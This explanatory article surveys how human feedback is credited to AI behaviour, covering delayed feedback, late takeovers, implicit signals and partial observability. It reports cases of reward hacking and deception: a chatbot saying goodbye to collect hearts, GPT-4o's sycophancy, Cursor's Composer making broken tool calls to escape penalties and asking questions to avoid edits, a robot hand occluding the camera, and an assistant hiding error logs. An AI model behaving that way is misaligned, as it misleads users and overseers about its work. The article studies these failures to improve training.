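Suppose people respond 0, 1, 2 or 3 steps late with probabilities of 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and praise arrives at step 10. Step 10 gets 0.1 of the credit, step 9 gets 0.5, step 8 gets 0.3 and step 7 gets 0.1. A learner that ignores delay gives all the credit to step 10, which is wrong nine times in ten.

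TAMER then compares the signal with a weighted sum of its predictions for the four steps:

$$\hat h = 0.1\,\hat H_{10} + 0.5\,\hat H_9 + 0.3\,\hat H_8 + 0.1\,\hat H_7.$$

If every prediction starts at 0 and praise counts as +1, the error is 1. With a step size of 1 and a separate prediction for each step, the predictions rise to 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The most likely target gets half the praise, but the rest goes to steps that may have been neutral or bad.

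Later signals can correct this if the actions occur in different orders. If the delay distribution is right and people comment equally often on every action, the weighted sum matches the average signal that each sequence of actions produces, so varied data will eventually give each action its correct value. But if a car always brakes at step 8 and turns at step 9, praise at step 10 could be for the braking, two steps late, or for the turn, one step late. Runs in which the car turns without braking would settle which, but more runs of the same kind would not.

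In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) replaced the simple predictor with a neural network and changed how credit is assigned. Their method moves the prediction for each recent step towards the full signal, weighted by the step's share of the credit. In the example, all four predictions move towards +1, but the update for step 9 has five times the weight of the update for step 10. The method also stores each signal and trains on it repeatedly, so a neutral step that always accompanies a good one can end up with the same score.

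### When the assumed delay is wrong

In *DQN-TAMER*, Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018) tested the effect of delayed feedback with simulated raters. An agent searched a small maze and earned a reward for reaching the goal. A programmed rater also gave +1 when the agent moved closer to the goal and −1 when it didn't. When this feedback arrived immediately, adding it to the reward improved learning. When it arrived up to two steps late and the agent still treated it as immediate, the agent did only about as well as one that received no feedback.

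Arakawa and colleagues' own method, DQN-TAMER, predicts human feedback and the maze's reward with separate networks and adds the two predictions when it chooses an action. It assumed that delays of 0, 1 and 2 steps were equally likely, when the true probabilities were 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, but it still performed best. The error was mild, since the assumed distribution covered every delay that could occur. They report no runs with the correct distribution, so their results don't show how much the mismatch reduced performance.

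A worse mismatch did hurt performance when Warnell and colleagues had people train agents to play an Atari bowling game. For one group, the software modelled delays as spread evenly between 0.28 and 4 seconds; for another, it used a distribution that Knox and Stone had suggested, with an average delay of about half a second. The first group's agents scored higher, and after 15 minutes of training, six of the nine outscored their trainers.

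The trainers tended to wait until they saw how many pins fell, so their feedback came 2 to 4 seconds after the throw or spin that mattered. The even distribution gives 54% of the credit to actions in that period, and the faster one gives them less than 1%. The groups had only nine and eight trainers, but this large difference in credit makes the result easy to believe. A distribution that is too broad gives some credit to irrelevant steps, but one that is too narrow can give almost none to the right step.

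There is no standard delay distribution. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021) describes the best choice as unclear and largely unexplored. The bowling result suggests that the best choice depends on the task as much as on human reflexes, because people may wait to see what an action leads to before they judge it.

### Late takeovers of a robot or vehicle

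People who supervise a robot or a self-driving car can give feedback by taking over the controls. In a training scheme called HG-DAgger, the policy learns to imitate what the expert does after taking over. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) examines what happens when the expert takes over late, perhaps because they were distracted or wanted to see whether the system would recover by itself. If a robot drifts off its path and the expert grabs the controls just before it hits a tree, the robot learns how to avoid trees but may not learn to stay on the path.

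Later takeovers made training less effective in a test with a simulated humanoid robot. The robot was trained with HG-DAgger on equally large sets of takeovers by a programmed expert. Its average reward was 4,165 with early takeovers, 3,714 with takeovers of average timing and 3,343 with late ones.

An earlier method treats the steps just before a takeover as bad. With late takeovers, the period has to be long enough to include the original mistake, and it then includes many harmless steps as well. Zhu and colleagues' method, Learning from Delayed Intervention (LfDI), compares whole stretches of behaviour instead. It assumes that the expert keeps a running total of the system's errors over a recent period and takes over when the total exceeds a threshold, $\alpha$:

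$$\sum_{i=t-k}^{t} c(s_i, a_i) > \alpha.$$

Here $c(s_i, a_i)$ is the cost of the action at step $i$ and $k$ sets the length of the period. The threshold is low for an attentive expert and high for a distracted one.

Suppose one stretch of driving ended in a takeover at a threshold of 3, and another passed without a takeover at a threshold of 2. The total cost was more than 3 for the first and at most 2 for the second, so the first was worse. If the thresholds were swapped, the cost would be more than 2 for the first and at most 3 for the second, so either could be worse. LfDI therefore uses a pair only when the threshold for the stretch that ended in a takeover is at least as high as the threshold for the other stretch.

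The method then fits a cost to each step by applying the Bradley-Terry model to the total costs of the paired stretches. Actions that appear often before takeovers and rarely elsewhere get high costs, and the policy learns to avoid them while also imitating the expert. Comparisons alone constrain the costs too loosely, so LfDI also adds random changes to the expert's actions and trains the cost function to return the size of each change. Without this addition, the car crashed, left the road or drove on the wrong side in 99% of the runs in a highway simulation.

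Zhu and colleagues tested LfDI with human experts in three driving simulations. They compared it with HG-DAgger and with a method that learned from human comparisons of pairs of driving clips, using at least as many comparisons as takeovers.

| Simulation | Measure | HG-DAgger | Clip comparisons | LfDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | Distance travelled (simulator units) | 510 | 513 | 928 |
| Highway | Runs ending in failure | 85% | 83% | 34% |
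| Roundabout | Tasks completed | 61% | 65% | 72% |
| Roundabout | Runs ending in failure | 36% | 32% | 24% |
| Intersection | Tasks completed | 52% | 51% | 51% |
| Intersection | Runs ending in failure | 45% | 46% | 40% |

LfDI's gain is large on the highway but modest at the intersection. The highway policy started poorly and so drew more than 2,200 takeovers, the most in any test, which gave LfDI more to learn from.

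LfDI gets its thresholds from the experts. After each takeover, the expert rated how serious the situation had become on a four-point scale, from a minor mistake (1) to a crash that had already happened or that they could no longer prevent (4). When the researchers replaced these ratings with the threshold they had asked the expert to aim for, highway failures rose from 34% to 58%. This was still better than the other methods, so rough labels are useful, though accurate ones work considerably better.

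The scale measures how serious the situation had become, which is easier to judge than a delay in seconds, but it doesn't show when the original mistake happened. The method can also fail when experts don't notice their own lapses in attention. If an expert looks away for ten seconds and the log still shows a threshold of 2, a dangerous stretch with no takeover will count as safe.

### Timing as evidence about the goal

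Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, use the timing of a correction as evidence of what the person wants. They analysed 3,585 corrections from a study in which 120 people supervised a robot arm putting blocks into coloured holes. The robot sometimes aimed at the wrong hole, and people could grab the arm and guide it at any time.

If the arm is heading for the blue hole, someone who wants the block in the blue hole has little reason to interfere, but someone who wants it in the red hole will step in once the mistake becomes apparent. Wang and colleagues trained a model to predict when people would intervene, given the robot's planned path and a possible goal. They then used Bayes' rule to work backwards from the time of a correction to the goal:

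$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{time}, \text{path}) \propto P(\text{time} \mid \text{goal}, \text{path}).$$

This form assumes that all goals are equally likely beforehand. Suppose people who want the red hole would intervene at a given moment with probability 0.3, and people who want the blue hole with probability 0.1. An intervention at that moment then makes red three times as likely as blue.

The researchers combined this estimate with one based on where the person grabbed the arm and which way they first moved it. For corrections in the first 90% of the robot's path, the combined estimate was more accurate than either alone. When they included corrections from the last 10%, the combined estimate was less accurate than the one based on position and movement. Timing added nothing once the person had let go of the arm, because people usually let go very close to the goal. Timing is therefore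 most useful to a robot that has to respond during the correction.

A late correction may mean that the robot has only just gone wrong, or that the person has only just noticed. Because the timestamp is consistent with both explanations, Zhu and colleagues ask the expert.

It is also unclear how timing changes as a system improves. Zhu and colleagues expect experts to trust a better policy and intervene later, so they raised the target threshold during training to imitate this. In an earlier study, Wang and colleagues found that people tended to intervene earlier, and sometimes unnecessarily, when the robot appeared more competent. Developers who fit a delay distribution at the start of training should therefore check it again later.

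### One judgement for a long answer

People usually rate a long answer after reading it, so the timing of the rating is little help in identifying which sentence prompted it. In standard RLHF, the reward model scores the finished answer as a whole, and the policy receives the entire score at the last token (a word or part of a word). The training algorithm then has to estimate which of the hundreds of earlier choices mattered.

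Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divide the reward model's score for an answer among its tokens. Their method, attention-based credit, uses the attention weights that the reward model already computes when it scores the answer. Each weight sets how much a token contributes to the calculation. The method rescales the weights to add up to one and gives each token that fraction of the score. If an answer scores 2 and a token has a rescaled weight of 0.1, the token receives 0.2. Because the shares add up to the original score, the policy that earns the most reward stays the same.

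In a test training a small language model to write positive film reviews, attention-based credit matched standard RLHF's best reward in fewer than half the steps. With a 7-billion-parameter chatbot, it raised the average reward during training from 5.78 to 6.55, and an AI judge preferred the chatbot's answers to the standard version's 69% of the time.

Much of the chatbot's gain in reward didn't depend on attention, since dividing the score equally among all the tokens gave an average reward of 6.44. But in the film review test, equal division did worse than standard RLHF, and in a summarisation test all three methods performed almost equally well. Standard training became unstable as the reviews got longer, while both ways of spreading the score remained stable.

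Attention weights are never negative, so every token's share of the reward has the same sign as the total. Suppose an answer about the stained jumper recommends blotting, which is worth +1, and then a hot wash, which is worth −2, for a total of −1. If the attention weights are 0.3 and 0.7, the blotting advice receives −0.3 and the hot wash −0.7, so the policy learns to avoid both. This division and the true one both add up to −1, so developers can't tell them apart from the total. They need ratings of answers that contain only one of the two pieces of advice, or a separate rating for each part, which takes more human time. Chan and colleagues suggest methods that can detect negative contributions, but these need much more computation.

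Attention weights reflect what the reward model relied on, which may differ from what the rater had in mind. If the model has learned to reward a confident tone, confident phrases may get most of the credit. Attention-based credit makes it easier to train a policy against the reward model, but it cannot correct errors in what the reward model learned from the feedback.

The problem grows when an AI agent carries out a long task. Suppose a user rejects a run of 40 steps because step 12 deleted an important file. If the software counts the rejection as −1 and divides it equally, every step loses 0.025, including the 39 that did no harm. A reward model that scores each step separately can do better if it learns from many runs with different combinations of steps. Only the sum of these scores has to fit the user's judgement, so a good step can keep a high score within a bad run. Christiano and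 colleagues used this approach for video clips, and LfDI uses it for stretches of driving.

### What to log

To estimate delays, developers need timestamps for both the behaviour and the feedback. Warnell and colleagues recorded the situation, action, start time and end time of each step, and the time and value of each feedback signal. In the bowling game, recording when the pins fell would also help, because trainers were reacting to the result and the ball took time to reach the pins. For takeovers, useful records include when control passed between the policy and the expert, how serious the expert thought the situation was, and which version of the policy was running.

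Chatbot developers can often do without a delay model by logging which answer each rating refers to. If each answer has its own rating buttons, a thumbs-down on laundry advice is recorded against that advice even if it comes the next morning, after the user has asked for several recipes. A typed complaint such as "it shrank" has no such link, so the software has to match it to an earlier answer by its content. The complaint may also come late because the damage took time to appear, rather than because the user reacted slowly.

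Timestamps show how much time passed between each step and the feedback, but not which step the person meant. To measure the delay, developers need some feedback whose target they already know. They could insert an obvious mistake, such as driving through a red light, into an otherwise faultless run and time the response. Repeating this for each rater and task would give them a measured distribution of delays to use instead of an assumed one.

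Even a measured distribution of delays will miss feedback that comes before the behaviour. In *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (2024), Knierim, Jain and colleagues recorded one person who said "yes" and "no" while demonstrating three Atari games. Some words were reactions to recent events and others were guidance about events still to come, so they matched each word with the play from half a second before it to half a second after it.

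TAMER would assign words spoken before an action to the wrong steps. If someone says "no" at step 10 to warn against the action at step 11, TAMER spreads the criticism over steps 7 to 10 and assigns none to step 11. Allowing negative delays would let it consider step 11, but would also add more candidate steps for every signal. The demonstrator was playing the game and knew what they were about to do, so people who only watch an agent may give fewer early signals, but they can still see a crash coming and shout before it happens.

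## Reading silence, clicks and follow-up messages

Most chatbot users are not trying to teach the system anything. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) puts the share of users willing to rate answers at 1 to 3%. Developers therefore also use implicit feedback, which is behaviour they treat as a judgement although the user did not intend it as one. They can collect a great deal of it from deployed chatbots at almost no cost. Most of these signals have at least two plausible readings, and so do deliberate reactions such as hearts.

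| User behaviour | One reading | Another reading | What could help decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reaction | The answer was poor | The user was satisfied and moved on | Asking a random sample of users |
| Copying an answer | The user found it useful | The user wanted to show someone its mistakes | What the user did with the text |
| A heart on the last message | That message was good | The whole conversation was good | Ratings of earlier messages |
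| Rephrasing a question | The answer was poor | The original question was unclear | An expert's rating of the first answer |
| An angry reply to a refusal | The refusal was wrong | The refusal was right but unwelcome | An expert's check of the request |

### What silence means

The simplest labelling rule gives an answer a 1 if the user reacted to it and a 0 if not. This treats silence as a bad sign, which is only sometimes right. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) studied this problem in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, where people trained a virtual dog to chase rats off a screen. After each action the trainer could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing. In 125 of 227 training sessions, the trainer usually rewarded correct actions but ignored mistakes. In 93 they usually responded to both, in 6 they usually punished mistakes but ignored correct actions, and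 in 3 they rarely responded.

Loftin and colleagues describe each trainer with two numbers. $\mu^+$ is the chance that the trainer stays silent after an action they consider correct, and $\mu^-$ is the chance that they stay silent after one they consider wrong. If trainers misjudge an action with probability $\varepsilon$, then

$$P(\text{silence} \mid \text{correct}) = (1-\varepsilon)\mu^+ + \varepsilon\mu^-, \qquad P(\text{silence} \mid \text{wrong}) = \varepsilon\mu^+ + (1-\varepsilon)\mu^-.$$

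A trainer who mainly gives rewards, with $\mu^+ = 0.1$, $\mu^- = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, stays silent after 14% of correct actions and 86% of wrong ones, so silence is evidence of about 6 to 1 that the dog made a mistake. If the trainer mainly punishes, with the values of $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ swapped, silence is evidence of about 6 to 1 that the dog was right. If the two values are equal, silence is not evidence either way.

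The I-SABL algorithm learns how each trainer uses silence during training. In situations where explicit feedback has already established the correct action, it checks whether the trainer tended to stay silent after right actions or wrong ones. It then interprets silence the same way in other situations. In the user studies, the algorithms that accounted for these habits needed less feedback than ones that treated feedback as a numerical reward.

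Habits also differ between groups of people. Volunteers, some recruited through dog-training communities, ran the first 227 sessions, and in 55% of those sessions they used the strategy of rewarding correct actions and ignoring mistakes. When paid online workers trained the same dog, the figure was 14%. An interpretation of silence learned from one group may therefore be wrong for another.

Silence is easiest to interpret when the user has to respond at once. A code-completion tool shows its suggestion where the programmer is typing, and pressing Tab accepts it. The example in RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, a software guide, records a rejection if the user makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds. This rule wrongly counts a programmer who looks away for 10 seconds as rejecting the suggestion, but it is probably right most of the time. Silence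 from chatbot users is harder to interpret because they don't need to respond to a good answer.

### Estimating satisfaction from copies

Users often copy factual answers that they like, but rarely copy casual conversation, however much they enjoy it. A reward model that treats every uncopied answer as bad will therefore undervalue conversation. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, try to correct for this with a method called ImplicitRM. It assumes that the software records a copy only if the user is satisfied and also acts:

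$$\text{copy} = \text{satisfied} \times \text{acts},$$

where each term is 0 or 1. This divides users into four hidden groups. Satisfied users who act leave a copy. Satisfied users who don't act, dissatisfied users who would have acted on a good answer, and dissatisfied users who would not have acted all leave the same empty record.

ImplicitRM adds two small networks to a language model whose own weights stay fixed. For each answer, one network estimates the probability $s$ that the user is satisfied, and the other estimates the probability $a$ that the user acts. If there was a copy, the user counts as satisfied. If there was none, the probability that the user was satisfied anyway is

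$$P(\text{satisfied} \mid \text{no copy}) = \frac{s(1-a)}{1-sa}.$$

With $s = 0.6$ and $a = 0.5$, this is 0.3/0.7, or 43%. The method trains the satisfaction network with 0.43 as the target for this answer, whereas the simple rule would use 0. By the same reasoning, the target for the action network is 0.2/0.7, or 29%. After each update, the method recalculates the targets from the new estimates.

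The researchers tested ImplicitRM on three datasets of rated answers and measured what fraction of the variation in the hidden ratings each reward model explained, with 1 being perfect.

| Dataset | Uncopied treated as bad | Best of 14 other methods | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

The advantage over the simple rule was largest when copies were rare. On UltraFeedback, it fell from about 0.65 to 0.10 as the share of satisfied users who copied rose from 10% to 90%. A 7-billion-parameter policy trained with ImplicitRM also scored better on one safety benchmark than a policy trained with the simple rule (0.88 against 0.77).

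The researchers simulated the copies in these tests. They split each dataset's ratings at the median into satisfied and dissatisfied, then generated copies with a formula in which satisfied users always acted and dissatisfied users acted half the time. They then hid copies at random to reach the rate they wanted. Every satisfactory answer therefore had the same chance of a copy, so the tests did not reproduce the difference between factual answers and casual conversation that motivated the method. They also broke the method's assumption that, for a given answer, acting does not depend on satisfaction.

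### Why copy rates cannot settle satisfaction

Wang and colleagues prove that ImplicitRM's training loss is unbiased, meaning it equals, on average, the loss they would calculate if they could see every user's satisfaction. The proof assumes that the estimated probabilities of the four groups are correct, but developers who knew the correct probabilities would already know how many silent users were satisfied.

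Suppose users copy a certain kind of answer 20% of the time. This could mean that 80% of users are satisfied and 25% of those copy the answer, or that 25% are satisfied and 80% of those copy it. If ImplicitRM starts from the first explanation, it calculates that 75% of the users who didn't copy were satisfied. Together with the 20% who copied, that makes 80% of all users satisfied, which matches the starting estimate. If it starts from the second, it calculates that 6.25% of the users who didn't copy were satisfied, and the total is again the starting 25%. If it starts from 50% for both satisfaction and copying when satisfied, it settles at about 45% for both.

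A million more records with the same copy rate would not favour any of these answers over the others. Real networks estimate many answers together, so their starting values and design may push them towards one explanation, but that push isn't evidence about what users thought.

If the chance that a satisfied user acts on an answer, such as by copying it, depends only on the request, then copy rates can rank two answers to the same request. If users copy one answer 20% of the time and the other 10% of the time, the first satisfies twice as many people, whatever that chance is. The rates still don't show whether either answer is good. The assumption fails when an answer's format affects copying, as when one answer puts a command in a box with a copy button and the other explains it in a sentence.

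Developers can find the level of satisfaction by asking a random sample of users directly, including those who copied nothing. A hundred replies would easily distinguish 80% from 25%, if the people who reply resemble those who don't. The replies would also test ImplicitRM's assumption that a copy always means satisfaction.

### Complaints, praise and follow-up questions

Users can explain what was wrong with an answer in a follow-up message, which they can't do with a click. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied two public collections of conversations. WildChat comes from people who got free access to ChatGPT models in exchange for sharing their logs, and LMSYS-Chat-1M from Chatbot Arena. Liu and colleagues sorted users' replies into praise, no feedback and four kinds of negative feedback: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, correcting an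 error, and asking for something that was missing.

Researchers disagree about how to read follow-up messages. In 34 WildChat conversations, Liu and colleagues found feedback in 30 of the users' second messages. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, had an AI model classify 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, and it labelled 82% neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive. Differences in sampling and definitions may explain some of the gap. Liu and colleagues count a request to label the y-axis of a plot as a sign that the first plot fell short, whereas Peng and colleagues treat relevant follow-up questions as engagement, which they count in the answer's favour.

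Praise can be misleading too. Liu and colleagues found that requests whose answers users praised were slightly more toxic than average. Some users praised the model for complying with requests it should have refused. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, many users used praise to encourage a model to carry out harmful tasks. A reward model trained on this praise would learn to reward compliance with harmful requests.

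To test whether complaints help training, Liu and colleagues took requests that had drawn complaints and had GPT-4o-mini write new answers, either from the request alone or with the complaint in view. They then trained two small models on each set of answers. These are the results for WildChat:

| Model | Benchmark | New answers written without the complaint | New answers written with the complaint |
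|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | MT-Bench (short questions) | 6.38 | 6.86 |
| Mistral-7B | MT-Bench (short questions) | 5.77 | 6.32 |
| Vicuna-7B | WildBench (complex questions) | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral-7B | WildBench (complex questions) | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Seeing the complaint helped on short questions and hurt on complex ones. With LMSYS conversations, one model improved slightly on short questions and the other didn't improve, while the loss on complex questions remained. Liu and colleagues suggest that the complex questions, which come from WildBench, already state clearly what the user wants, so a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes follows them less closely.

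Another of their tests supports this explanation. On LMSYS conversations, a reward model compared new answers written with and without the complaint. It preferred the answers written with the complaint 48% of the time when given both the request and the complaint, but only 19% when given the request alone. Many complaints apparently add a requirement that the first message did not contain. Developers can avoid teaching the policy to guess at such requirements by training on the request and the complaint together.

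### Repairing and reusing complaints

Peng and colleagues used follow-up messages to train a reward model called WildReward. An AI model sorted the messages into five levels of satisfaction: explicit rejection, error correction, neutral ambiguity, positive engagement and explicit satisfaction. The researchers reclassified a neutral message as positive if it came within two turns of praise and concerned a similar topic. They dropped the remaining neutral cases, leaving 186,000 examples with labels from 1 to 4. The reward model predicts three probabilities, one each for the label exceeding 1, 2 and 3. Its score is 1 plus their sum, so probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 give a score of 2.8.

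Users often complained when the chatbot correctly refused a harmful request. Peng and colleagues had the AI model look for these cases and correct the labels. It changed only 572 labels, about 0.3% of the final dataset. When the right response was to refuse, the smaller of their two reward models preferred the refusal 90% of the time with the corrections and 29% without them.

But the repair also reduced accuracy from 97% to 72% when the request was harmless and the right response was to help. Peng and colleagues emphasise the gain, but the gain and the drop together suggest that the repair replaced a bias against refusing with a milder bias towards it. Checking complaints about both mistaken and correct refusals might help developers find a better balance.

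The larger WildReward model scored 86% on RewardBench, compared with 95% for the best conventional reward model in the comparison. On the hard part of RM-Bench, where an answer's style can distract from errors in its content, it scored 70%, compared with 63% for the best conventional model, possibly because real users complain more about mistakes than about style. Reward models trained on the same amount of data did better when the messages came from ten times as many users.

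DRIFT uses complaints without training a reward model. In its main dataset, drawn from WildChat, 12% of conversations showed dissatisfaction and 5% showed satisfaction. The method uses each answer that drew a complaint as the rejected answer in a preference pair. To get the chosen answer, it gives the current policy the conversation, including the complaint, and asks it for a better answer. It then trains the policy on these pairs with DPO and repeats the process.

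DRIFT raised a 7-billion-parameter model's WildBench score from 48.7 to 51.7. It also raised the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, another benchmark, from 37.7% to 46.6%, but only from 39.7% to 42.7% after adjusting for answer length. A rival method that used answers that had satisfied users as the preferred examples made the model worse.

DRIFT assumes that the new answer is better than the old one. Its gains also don't prove that the complaints mattered, because the training might work by steering the policy away from the style of older ChatGPT answers in general. Pairing the new answers with randomly selected old ones would test this. Liu and colleagues ran a similar control for their own method and found that training on requests that had drawn complaints gave slightly worse results on WildBench than training on random requests.

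### Hearts as a reward

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a chatbot to get more heart reactions from users. Users of Meta's AI assistant can press and hold a message to leave a heart, and they did so for about 0.1% of messages. The researchers labelled those messages 1 and all others 0, and trained a reward model to predict the label.

A label of 0, meaning that the user left no heart, is almost no evidence about whether the message was satisfactory. If half of all messages satisfy users and 0.2% of satisfied users leave a heart, then 0.1% of messages receive one, which matches the observed rate, and about half of the messages labelled 0 were satisfactory. The reward model therefore learns which messages attract hearts, which may have little to do with overall quality. Han and colleagues found that the model was poor at distinguishing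 factual answers from false ones.

They chose hearts partly because these predicted whether users would come back. When the share of hearts on a user's first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of that user returning in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. But people who enjoy chatbots may leave more hearts and return more often. The evidence that the reward model could predict hearts is stronger. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the model's average scores correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests.

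Han and colleagues then trained three versions of the chatbot with different weights on the heart reward, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. They tested each version live on at least a million messages.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

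The 28% gain means about 128 hearts per 100,000 messages instead of 100. The chatbot became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions and tried to end conversations early. At the highest weight, it sometimes answered unclear messages by repeatedly saying goodbye.

Users often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. The user may be thanking the chatbot for everything that came before, but the heart is attached to the farewell. The policy exploited this credit assignment error. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high, so that a farewell gets no reward unless the conversation is over.

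The heart model also penalised proper refusals, because users rarely leave hearts on them. Filtering the training data barely helped, so Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to counteract this, but safety scores still fell slightly.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Thumbs ratings contributed to the best-known failure of this kind. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI knew something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

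OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, covering qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memory and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs ratings had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

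A modest change in weights can reverse a model's behaviour. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. If the primary signal has a weight of 0.8 and the thumbs signal 0.2, the candid answer wins by 0.4, but changing the weights to 0.6 and 0.4 makes the flattering answer win by 0.2. Neither of OpenAI's accounts includes the real weights or a separate test of the thumbs signal, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the problem that signal caused.

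Several checks before the release failed to stop it:

- Automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy.
- Safety tests concentrated on direct harm by malicious users.
- In a live trial, the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. Sycophancy was not among the concerns they raised explicitly, and some were more worried about its tone and style.

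OpenAI released the update despite the testers' doubts because the signals from users were positive, and later called this the wrong decision. The live trial was a weak check on the new reward because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs ratings, along with users' choices between answers and how much they use the model. If users give a thumbs-up to flattery, a policy trained on thumbs ratings will flatter them and then do well in the trial. The expert testers were the only check independent of user feedback that had raised a warning.

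OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and promised to revise how it collected and used feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. A fuller account later that week added changes to the release process. OpenAI would test for sycophancy before each release and treat problems with personality, reliability, deception and hallucination as reasons to block a release, even when live trials looked good. It would also give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and publish each update's known limitations. In August 2025, OpenAI said that it had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness.

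### Continuous training on user behaviour

By 2026, some developers were retraining models on user behaviour several times a day. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, had already trained its code-completion model on whether users accepted its suggestions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar system for Composer, Cursor's model for larger coding tasks. In about five hours, the company collects user responses, converts them into rewards, updates the model, runs automated tests and releases the new version.

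In a live comparison, edits by the updated model were 2.3% more likely to remain in the user's code, and users sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. An edit that remains may be correct, or the user may not have checked it. With code, users may at least discover a faulty edit when it breaks the program.

Composer also learned to avoid feedback. The training system originally discarded any example in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command to read a file. Composer began to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Suppose success earns +1, failure earns −1 and a discarded example earns 0. On a task with a 30% chance of success, a real attempt earns −0.4 on average, so a broken call earns more. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

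Another problem arose because part of the reward depended on Composer's edits. The model learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it could not lose points for code it had not written. Some of these questions were useful, which made the problem harder to spot, but monitoring showed that the model was editing less and less. Cursor changed the reward to stop the decline.

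Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than simulated tests because they are trying to get something done, but this depends on what users can see when they respond. Programmers noticed when Composer failed to do the work, whereas the people who tried the GPT-4o update before its release seemed to like it. Composer usually gets a response within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect responses to become rarer but clearer as coding agents take on longer tasks, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit.

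## Ratings given without knowing what happened or what will follow

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI used human comparisons to train a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. Raters watched through a single camera, and the policy learned to hold the hand between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp. The raters honestly reported what they saw, and more ratings from the same camera would only have reinforced the mistake. The researchers fixed the problem by adding lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

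### Scoring a belief

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what RLHF learns when raters see only part of what a system did. Let $s$ be the full course of events and $o$ the part the rater sees. The rater forms a belief $B(s \mid o)$ about how likely each course of events is, and scores the average:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(o) = \sum_s B(s \mid o)\, G(s),$$

where $G(s)$ is the true total reward. The rater's choices then follow the Bradley-Terry model, with this average in place of the true reward. Standard RLHF assumes that raters see everything, so its reward model learns $G_{\text{obs}}$, and the policy learns to behave in ways that look good.

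Lang and colleagues define two ways this can go wrong, both compared with a policy that earns the most true reward. In deceptive inflation, the trained policy looks better to raters, and they overestimate its reward by more on average. In overjustification, raters underestimate the trained policy's reward by less, but it earns less true reward. Their example of overjustification is a PhD student who has one hour a week with an adviser. The student could explain the week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest planning, but instead spends the whole hour proving how much they did.

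They proved that if a given course of events always looks the same to the rater, a policy that is best according to the ratings but not in truth must show at least one of these faults when compared with any truly best policy that isn't also best according to the ratings. Neither definition requires the policy to intend anything. DPO has the same problem, because it learns from the same comparisons.

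### A hidden error message

In one example, an AI assistant has installed graphics drivers and can now try to install CUDA, a package that depends on them. The rater sees only a log. The assistant can stop, install CUDA with normal logging, or install it with an option that discards error messages. With a penalty of 1 for hiding a failure, the rewards are as follows.

| What happens after the drivers | True total reward | What the log adds |
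|---|---|---|
| The assistant stops | 1 | Nothing |
| CUDA installs successfully | 11 | A success message |
| CUDA fails with normal logging | −4 | An error message |
| CUDA fails with errors hidden | −5 | Nothing |

Suppose half of all attempts succeed. Normal logging then earns more on average (3.5) than hiding errors (3). But a rater who finds nothing about CUDA in the log can't tell whether the assistant stopped or hid a failure. If the rater considers the two equally likely, they score the log −2, which is higher than the −4 they give a visible failure. Hiding errors then appears to earn 4.5 on average, more than normal logging, so RLHF trains the assistant to hide errors unless the rater believes that a log with no mention of CUDA conceals a failure more than 83% of the time.

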